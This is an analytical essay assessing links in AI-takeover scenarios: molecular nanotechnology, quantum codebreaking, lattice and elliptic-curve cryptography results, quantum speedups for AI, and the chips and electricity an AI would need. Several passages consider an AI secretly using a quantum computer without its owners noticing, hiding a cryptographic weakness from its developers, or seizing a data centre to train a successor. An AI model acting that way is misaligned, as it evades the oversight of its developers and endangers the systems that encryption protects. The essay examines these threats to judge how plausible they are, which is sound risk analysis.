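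The idea comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide and react. Drexler proposed machines, which he called *assemblers*, that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot to build a product piece by piece according to a plan. If an assembler could build other assemblers, their number would soon become very large. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that this kind of manufacturing doesn't need machines that roam around copying themselves, but by then the public associated the idea mainly with such machines.

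Its best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize. In 2001 he argued that building things atom by atom would take "magic fingers", for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room for enough fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom they were carrying might stick to them.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells do precise chemistry without them. Enzymes hold molecules in position while they react, and the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins building blocks in an order set by the genes. The two men continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News, where *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. According to the Foresight Institute,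 which Drexler co-founded, Smalley now accepted that an assembler could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome.

Smalley then asked what such a machine could make. Enzymes work in water, and life in water has never produced a steel girder or a silicon chip. Without enzymes, he said, pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the reaction you want. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and that careful mechanical positioning would prevent unwanted reactions.

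Smalley's case had become weaker. He began by claiming that assemblers were impossible, and ended closer to claiming that nobody had shown any chemistry that would let assemblers build what Drexler promised. The New Atlantis, a magazine, said a year later that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That may be right, but a machine that survives criticism stays at "designed on paper" until an experiment moves it further.

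The US National Research Council reached a similar view when the government had it review the national nanotechnology programme. One chapter of the review, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), drew on a workshop of experts that a committee held in February 2005. The committee took biological machinery working outside a cell as a model for future manufacturing, but thought the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and found no experiments that would support a prediction. It called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis", a term quoted in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended experiments to test the theory.

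### What happened in the laboratory

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to put carbon atoms in chosen places on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

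In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, looked into what had become of the project. Its publications were all theoretical, and only one experimental team had joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had been a sceptic and became involved after debating a supporter in 2004. He told titotal that his team had given up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without such images an experimenter can't tell whether an atom has landed there.

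The team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and used a microscope's tip to flip atoms on its surface back and forth. This was an achievement, but it didn't add any atoms to the surface. The collaboration received much less money than its members wanted, and it seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

The record up to 2023 looks like this:

| Claim | How far it had got |
|---|---|
| Moving single atoms across a surface | Demonstrated: IBM researchers wrote the company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990 |
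| Molecules that work as lifts, muscles or axles | Demonstrated: their inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2016 |
| A molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere | Demonstrated, with chemical changes driving it instead of mechanical force |
| Placing carbon atoms on diamond with a mechanical tool | Simulated only |
| Building a complex diamond structure in this way | Designed on paper |
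| A factory of such tools that copies itself | Designed on paper |

Simulations can't replace the missing experiment. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for so many atoms, so physicists use approximations. In one of the project's papers, the simulated tool failed to leave its carbon atoms behind four times out of five. In a later paper that used a more advanced simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. titotal found that result suspicious because the atoms would be settling into a state of higher energy, but a reader suggested how it could be correct. Only a laboratory experiment could settle the question. According to the first paper, two such tools would also stick together if they met, which is a serious problem for a factory with billions of them.

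This leaves the diamond factory at about level 2 on NASA's scale. That rating is well supported, but titotal's estimate that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it ever worked, is one person's guess. The evidence that the technology will never work is much weaker than the evidence for the rating, since ten months of failure by one team is very little evidence. Readers of titotal's account also knew of at least two companies that were still pursuing the idea.

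### The replies

Bacteria show that self-replicating molecular machinery is physically possible. A bacterium is a machine made of molecules that copies itself, in some species within half an hour. But its existence doesn't show that anyone can make such a machine out of diamond. Biological machines are soft, most of them need water, and evolution took billions of years to produce them. Diamond machines therefore remain "designed on paper", even though bacteria are "produced at scale".

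Some readers took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for engineered organisms that could use materials only factories make today. That claim is more modest than Drexler's and may well be more likely, but it needs separate evidence because the calculations about diamond tools don't support it. Others replied that the machines were only an illustration, which is relevant to the overall risk but not to whether anyone can build them.

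A harder objection for titotal to answer is that the 60 years assume human researchers, while the scenarios involve an AI far more capable than any human. He had deliberately left out an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and considered mainly the next decade or so. He expected AI to speed up the calculations and some of the laboratory work. But experiments can't be repeated as fast as a program can play Go, at a hundred thousand games a minute, because a laboratory has to wait for parts to arrive and samples to be ready. An AI could run an automated laboratory with thousands of robots, but someone would first have to build it without nanotechnology. Another reader observed that a patient AI could wait weeks for each simulation, and might accept a project that took years, unless it was racing against other AIs.

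The refutation of ETH helps separate these possibilities. An AI removed that decades-old limit without physical experiments, because a proof needs only reasoning and a computer can check it. Better reasoning could likewise improve the diamond simulations or produce a design that nobody has considered, but it can't by itself show whether an atom has landed on a surface that almost nobody can image. A scenario in which an AI has these machines within days therefore also requires either that the AI can predict the chemistry well enough to succeed on its first attempt, or that it has a laboratory where it can fail many times very quickly. Physics rules out neither, but nobody has demonstrated either for machines like Drexler's.

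## Quantum computing as a link

Quantum computers are much further along than Drexler's assemblers. Laboratories run small ones, and physicists have published detailed resource estimates for one large enough to break encryption. For the codebreaker scenario to happen, someone must build such a machine and keep it running, an AI must gain access to it, and the targets must control something important and still rely on breakable encryption.

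### How a quantum computer would break a code

RSA, one of the main encryption schemes on the internet, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each user publishes a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. In the common version, RSA-2048, the number is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. An ordinary computer might need billions of years to factor it, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

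In 1994 Peter Shor found a faster way to factor numbers on a quantum computer, by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and $2^2 = 4$. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is usually far too long for anyone to find by writing out the remainders.

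An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a *qubit*, the quantum version, can be in a weighted combination of the two. Describing $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ weights. Measuring them gives only one result, at random, with chances that depend on the weights, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one, as people often assume. Shor's method makes the weights of the useless results cancel out, so that the measurement reveals how often the pattern in the problem repeats. This works only because the problem has the right kind of pattern, which most problems lack.

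Qubits are also unreliable. Most of the estimates below assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, and factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one *logical qubit* over many *physical qubits*, which the machine checks and corrects continually. In the best-known scheme, the surface code, the physical qubits form a square grid and interact only with their neighbours. A grid of width $d$ needs $2d^2 - 1$ physical qubits, including those that do the checking, so one logical qubit at width 25 needs 1,249. Widening the grid makes errors much rarer if the physical qubits' own error rate is low enough.

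Most of the machine is there to correct errors, so a better way of correcting them can make it much smaller.

### From 20 million qubits to 10,000

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He kept the same hardware assumptions and reduced the qubit count mainly through more compact arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits.

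The next reductions also changed the hardware. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues), written at the company Iceberg Quantum, brought the number of qubits needed below 100,000 by using codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between qubits that aren't neighbours. In March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Xu, Cain and colleagues) used single atoms that lasers hold in place and can move, which makes distant connections easier. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo and Goudarzi) used a design in which one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare, and assumed that this kind never happens.

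| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with links between neighbours, 0.1% errors, a round of checks every microsecond |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same errors and speed, with longer links |
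| Xu and colleagues, March 2026, smallest version | About 10,000 | About 120 years | Movable atoms |
| Xu and colleagues, March 2026, faster version | About 100,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, with more speculative engineering |
| Pappalardo and Goudarzi, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with only one kind of error |

Physics World reports running times for atom-based quantum computers that make the well-known figure of 10,000 qubits much less alarming. A machine of that size would take 120 years to break one key, which is too long to be practical.

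Multiplying qubits by days gives a rough measure of the total work. The 2019 design needs nearly 7 million qubit-days and the 2025 design at most about 7 million, so much of the twentyfold reduction in size came from letting a smaller machine run for longer. The February 2026 design needs about 3 million, and the smallest atomic machine would need more than 400 million. Nobody has designed the machine that a scenario writer describes by combining the 10,000 qubits of one design with the eight-hour runtime of another.

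Hardware can matter as much as the method. Webster and colleagues calculate that, at error rates typical of atoms, their design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month if each round of checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond. That is about a hundred times their headline figure. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the number of qubits needed by a machine that uses atoms at fifty times that of the smallest version in the table.

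In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at Google compared only estimates that assume similar hardware. They doubt that the Iceberg design would be easier to build than a larger, simpler machine. Each qubit would need links to ten others, some of them crossing, and researchers have not simulated the codes extensively or found efficient ways to interpret the checks. The Google researchers consider a machine with half a million qubits on an ordinary grid better understood and probably more feasible. Google builds that kind of machine, but its objections are specific enough for others to test.

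Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web and most cryptocurrencies, is an easier target than RSA, and Shor's method breaks it too. The Google researchers estimate that half a million qubits could find a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 18 minutes. They withheld their circuit and published a mathematical proof that they had it. This delayed outsiders by about three months. By June, Schrottenloher (2026) had described an alternative in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that needed about 1.5% more logical qubits and somewhat fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

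### What the machines can do

In March 2026, Xu and colleagues put the most advanced quantum processors at no more than a few hundred physical qubits. Google's Willow chip has 105. A Caltech laboratory had trapped an array of 6,100 atoms but had not used it for computation. Experiments with smaller arrays have demonstrated error correction and run calculations on hundreds of atoms. In December 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) still described codebreaking machines as unavailable.

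A codebreaking quantum computer is partly demonstrated on the scale from "forbidden by physical law" to "available to this actor by this date". The main parts work, but nobody has combined enough of them or kept a large computation going for days.

Both sceptics and alarmists have drawn firm conclusions from estimates that later changed. In 2019, the estimate was 20 million qubits, and only a few dozen were available. That gap did not show that the machine was impossible in practice, because the estimate applied to only one design. By 2026, the smallest design needed 10,000 qubits, and 6,100 atoms had been trapped. These figures do not mean that the machine is almost finished, because computing with atoms is much harder than holding them still, and the smallest design is far too slow for the scenario.

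The downward trend in resource estimates doesn't establish a date either. A new paper can cut an estimate tenfold at once, but a laboratory still has to make the qubits. The Google researchers also warn against expecting steady growth, because a team may be stuck for years on one obstacle to a larger machine and then advance quickly after solving it.

### Access and targets

The running time also affects whether an AI could use the machine secretly. If breaking one key takes a month, the AI has to control one of the world's few large quantum computers for that long without its owners noticing, or persuade them to help. An 18-minute job would be easier to hide among other customers' work. A scenario that depends on secret use therefore needs either a fast design or careless owners, and the fast designs require the most qubits or the most optimistic assumptions about hardware.

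The targets are also changing their encryption. *Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to switch to it by the end of 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news story for The Record, gives the American deadlines. The most important systems must switch by 2030 for agreeing secret keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, and federal agencies must finish by 2035.

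These deadlines matter more to the scenario than another small change in the number of qubits. If the machine arrives in 2029, many important targets will not have moved to quantum-resistant encryption. By 2040 most should have, though some equipment, such as a water pump or a hospital scanner, will have been overlooked.

Messages sent under older encryption will remain exposed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. An AI could use this information for blackmail or espionage, but decrypting a letter from 2026 wouldn't give it access to a power station's control system in 2036. Forging the signature on a software update would usually be more useful for gaining direct control, though it works only while the target still trusts the old type of signature.

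### Anthropic's lattice results

The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. If a quantum computer could break these standards too, switching to them would not protect the targets.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that unreleased Claude models had found. One describes a quantum attack on problems related to the two standards. The other three strengthen the case for schemes that use less structured lattices. These schemes are slower but may be harder to attack. The company had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026).

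The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of components in the lattice, the running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ measures the size of each component. This grows much more slowly than an exponential. In the standards $n$ is 256, so with logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula would give $256^8 = 2^{64}$ operations. The actual cost is far above $2^{1000}$, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. As with the new methods for 3-SAT, the formula leaves out most of the cost.

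The speedup appears as each component gets larger, so it matters less for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, whose stronger versions keep $n$ at 256 and add more components. Against the current standards, the attack is much slower than older attacks that were already impractical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the group, told Shao that running it would take something like a computer much larger than the observable universe.

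NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged the necessary resources to be "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". Neither body advised delaying the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a far smaller quantum computer would break the older encryption.

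CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will ever affect a real system. It recommends standardising more schemes based on different mathematics and making them easy to swap. Those precautions are sensible because researchers had not foreseen the ideas behind the attack. The results slightly raise the long-term chance that a target in the codebreaker scenario will still be vulnerable after changing its encryption, but they don't help an AI break in during this decade.

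### The discoveries that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

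At first it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The same day, Whitehouse told journalists that there had been a separate discovery, which was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He declined to say which algorithms, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

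On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

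Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thinks the discovery is probably an attack that works on ordinary computers and affects 256-bit elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without big progress on quantum computers as well, and that the NSA mentions no such progress. The inference is reasonable, but nobody with access to the details has confirmed it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one 256-bit elliptic curve was broken. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack takes less work than the scheme was supposed to require, even if the attack still needs too much computation for anyone to use.

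By 1 December at least two companies knew about these weaknesses, but a sceptic who had read every published paper would have found no sign of them. Checking a link against public evidence can show that an attack is possible, but it can't rule out a better one that hasn't been published. The risk of missing something is greatest in a field where AI models find results quickly and the models' owners have good reasons to keep those results secret. The risk is smaller for a large quantum computer, which is harder to hide because it needs a building, suppliers and many staff.

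### Whether the scenario needs a quantum computer

An AI can attack cryptography by reasoning about it, and there is already a public example. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. In general, halving the strength of a key that takes $2^{128}$ steps to break leaves $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

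Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack gave no access to any real system. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but RSA and elliptic curves have survived decades of attempts to break them and deserve more trust. The unpublished discoveries weaken the case for that trust because they concern cryptography in use, but officials don't expect criminals to be able to exploit them.

A quantum computer is therefore only one way an AI could break encryption to gain power. The AI could instead find a mathematical weakness that ordinary computers can exploit. That route needs no quantum computer, month-long run or guarded laboratory. The AI would still have to turn the weakness into an attack it has the resources to run, keep it secret from its developers, and find a target that has not changed its encryption.

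| Link in the original scenario | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a large enough quantum computer | Partly demonstrated; processors have hundreds of qubits, and practical designs need tens of thousands to a million |
| It runs long enough | Error correction works on a small scale; nobody has shown a run of days on a large machine |
| The AI gets the use of it | Depends on the owners; easier if the job takes minutes |
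| Targets still rely on breakable encryption | True of many systems now, and of fewer each year |
| Breaking it gives the AI control of something that matters | Depends on the target; forged signatures are more useful than old messages |

The original scenario, set in 2027, is very unlikely because it needs a quantum computer hundreds of times larger than any working today. At later dates, such a machine is more likely to exist, but vulnerable targets will be less common. The scenario is most plausible if the machine comes early or organisations miss their deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption. The new warnings make it less plausible, since anyone who replaces their encryption because of a secret weakness also gets protection from a quantum computer.

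The broader claim that an AI could gain power by breaking encryption has become more likely this year. The lack of a large quantum computer in 2025 was a good reason to doubt the quantum route, but not to reject the broader claim, because an AI might break encryption without one. How much more likely the claim has become depends mostly on how much computing power the unpublished attacks need, which outsiders can't yet judge.

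### Would a quantum computer make AI far more capable?

In other scenarios, an AI gets a quantum computer, runs itself on it and becomes vastly more intelligent. The idea sounds natural because today's AI consists largely of calculations on huge grids of numbers, and describing the state of a few hundred qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The best technical support for this link is a method that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009 for solving systems of linear equations, which appear throughout machine learning. Ordinary methods take at least as many steps as there are unknowns. With the quantum method, the number of steps can grow with only the logarithm of the number of unknowns. For a million unknowns, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

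Scott Aaronson set out the conditions in *Read the Fine Print* (2015). The machine must load the data into qubits quickly, because reading a million numbers one at a time would erase its advantage before the calculation starts. The equations need a structure that the machine can process efficiently, and a small change in the data must not change the answer enormously. Finally, the answer is a quantum state, which fits into 20 qubits for a million unknowns. Measuring those qubits gives only 20 bits, so getting all million values requires repeating the calculation about a million times.

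An application can meet all these conditions if it needs only a summary of the answer, such as a weighted average. Training a language model fits them badly, because trillions of words of training data have to be loaded into the machine and the result, billions of separate numbers, has to be read out.

Even when a quantum method meets the conditions, an equally fast ordinary method may exist that nobody has found. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum method for recommending products, such as films, that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary one. Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student, prove that no ordinary method could match it. In 2018 Tang instead found one that nearly did. It samples the data in a way that imitates what the quantum method gets from its quick loading, and researchers soon extended the idea to several other problems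 in machine learning. The exponential advantage on those problems had come from comparing quantum methods with ordinary methods that could be greatly improved. Tang's approach works only when a few underlying factors explain most of the data, and the quantum versions may still be faster by a smaller margin.

Many of the remaining speedups are *quadratic*. If an ordinary computer has to try $N$ possible answers, a quantum computer needs about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. For a trillion possible answers, that is about a million steps, but error correction makes each one very slow. Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google concluded in *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (2021) that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage over ordinary computers.

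A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that testing one answer takes 1,000 operations, that an AI chip does $10^{14}$ operations a second, and that an error-corrected quantum computer does $10^5$. With a quadratic speedup, which needs only about $\sqrt{N}$ steps to search $N$ answers, the quantum computer overtakes a single chip only on problems that take both of them at least four months or so. Against 10,000 chips, which can divide the answers among themselves, the problem has to take over 3,000 years. With a quartic speedup, which needs only about $N^{1/4}$ steps, the quantum computer would overtake the 10,000 chips in about four minutes. Whether a quantum computer is faster therefore depends heavily on the size of the speedup, so a scenario has to specify it.

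A theorem from November 2026 limits how often large speedups can occur. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can get by with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer on only a small share of inputs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Shor's method doesn't contradict the theorem, because the lists it examines have a repeating pattern that random lists almost never have.

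The theorem doesn't rule out quantum AI. It counts readings of the data, not the calculations between those readings. Photographs and sentences are also far from random, and the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage on random data when the task is to find something. So an advocate of quantum AI needs to identify a useful pattern in the data, or something useful to find, and a method that exploits it.

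Better evidence for the advocates comes from problems that are quantum to begin with. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed that a machine that stores and processes quantum states together can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments, and demonstrated the advantage with up to 40 qubits. Quantum computers may also have an advantage in simulating materials. Webster and colleagues estimate that 58,000 physical qubits, down from a previous best estimate of 940,000, could calculate the lowest energy of a standard model of electrons at a size ordinary computers can't handle. Each run would take a few minutes. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) gathers cases where the speedup is more than quadratic, and identifies the elliptic-curve problem behind today's encryption as an especially clear one.

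An AI with a quantum computer like that could become much better at chemistry or designing materials, and it could train ordinary models on the results. This might matter a lot in a scenario about a new battery or drug. But having the quantum computer gives no reason to expect the AI to become better at writing software, planning or persuading people. AI systems have made rapid progress in those skills on ordinary chips.

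## Computing power and electricity as links

Ordinary chips are easier to count than qubits. Companies make them by the million, and every one needs electricity. But scenario writers often say that an AI takes over a data centre or trains a much larger successor, and leave readers to work out how many chips that takes, how much power the chips draw, how long the job lasts and what it costs.

### Turning a claim into quantities

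Two formulas do most of the work:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{share of top speed achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

$$\text{power} = \text{chips} \times \text{watts per chip} \times \text{overhead}$$

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about $10^{15}$ a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. The research group Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At top speed, the chips would have done about $10^{26}$ operations. The training took $4 \times 10^{25}$, so they averaged about 40% of their top speed.

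Suppose an AI in a scenario spends 100 days training its successor on a million accelerators (chips built for AI), each as fast as an H100 and drawing about 1 kW. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) prices an H100 at $30,000 and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the hardware | 1 million × 1 kW | 1 GW |
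| Power including cooling | 1 GW × 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 GW |
| Operations | $10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds | $3.5 \times 10^{27}$, about 170 times GPT-4's training |
| Electricity bill | 1.2 GW × 2,400 hours × 10 cents per kWh | About $290 million |
| Price of the chips | 1 million × $30,000 | $30 billion |

At the end of 2026, such a project would fill the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the hardware at New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW in November. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW, roughly the average power use of the city of San Diego. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for New Carlisle means between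 740 and 1,450 MW.

The project's power demand also depends on what the 1 kW covers. An H100 draws 700 W, but Epoch counted 1,700 W after adding the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the power distribution. If the scenario's 1 kW is for the chip alone and the other equipment's power use rises in proportion, the project needs about 2.4 GW, more than any of these sites can draw today.

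Sites with a million accelerators have been demonstrated, but an AI would have that many only if it could use nearly a whole site. Building such a site in secret would be difficult. Epoch finds these sites from satellite images and building permits, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible from above.

An AI could instead spread the work over many sites. The chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so a million AI chips is a fairly small part of the world's supply. Spreading the work out is well suited to running many copies of a finished AI, because the copies can mostly work separately. It is harder when training one large model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The scenario therefore has to specify whether the AI is running copies or training a model.

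### How long training can keep growing

When Epoch published its study in 2024, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would take $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. A million H100 chips would take about 16 years to complete that run. Epoch considered four things that might prevent it.

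| Possible limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
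| Latency (delays within and between chips) | Networks like those of 2024 | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Latency limits training because each step has to wait for the one before, so beyond some point extra chips don't make the run finish sooner. Epoch concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP was probably feasible and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

A resource estimate can depend heavily on the improvements it allows for, as the power estimate shows. The run would be 5,000 times as large as Llama's, which drew 27 MW. Simple multiplication gives 135 GW, more than a quarter of the electricity the United States generates. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW. If companies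 were unwilling to train for longer, the run would need about 17 GW.

Two years later, the forecast for single sites looks conservative, since New Carlisle has already passed the low end of its 2030 range. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest that Epoch expects anyone to finish by 2028, would have about 2.3 GW for its hardware. A 6 GW run would still need a much larger site or several linked ones.

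The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used for training was. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. Training can grow faster than the chip supply only if each run lasts longer or takes a larger share of the chips. That share has some room to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. But even a company that took over all of it couldn't repeat that increase the next year.

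Electricity looks scarcer in any one place than in total. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of global demand, up from 485 in 2025. A 6 GW run lasting nine months would use about 39 terawatt-hours, or 4% of the 950. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the agency was still warning in November 2026 that data centres' consumption could double by 2030.

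The harder problem is getting equipment and power to the right site on time. Grid connections are slow, gas turbines are in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. To keep its supply reliable, a company that generates its own power from gas has to build 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. The agency thinks these bottlenecks make the fastest growth less likely in the next few years, but it also thinks investment in removing them could lead to faster growth after 2030.

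Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power must slow because larger projects take longer. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, while a site ten times as large usually takes years. The paper's example is Meta's Hyperion, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch's November list gives a completion date of 2028, so lead times may be increasing less than the paper suggests, though Meta still has to meet the new date.

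Funding could limit AI growth before electricity does. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring annual investment to about $6.6 trillion in 2030, more than Japan's economy produces in a year. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth at current rates as feasible until 2030, but lists a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

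A scenario set in 2028 can reasonably include a training run many times larger than today's, but one set in 2035 can't simply extend the old trend. Five more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the 2030 run by about 1,000. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving at the 28% a year that Epoch assumed, the run would need about 1,800 GW, one and a half times the capacity of all the power stations in the United States. The scenario's author would have to explain where the power comes from, or why the AI no longer needs so many operations.

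### The physical floor

Better chips do more with each watt, but physics limits how far this can go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value. The lost information can't simply vanish, so it leaves as heat. The minimum for each bit is

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

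where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

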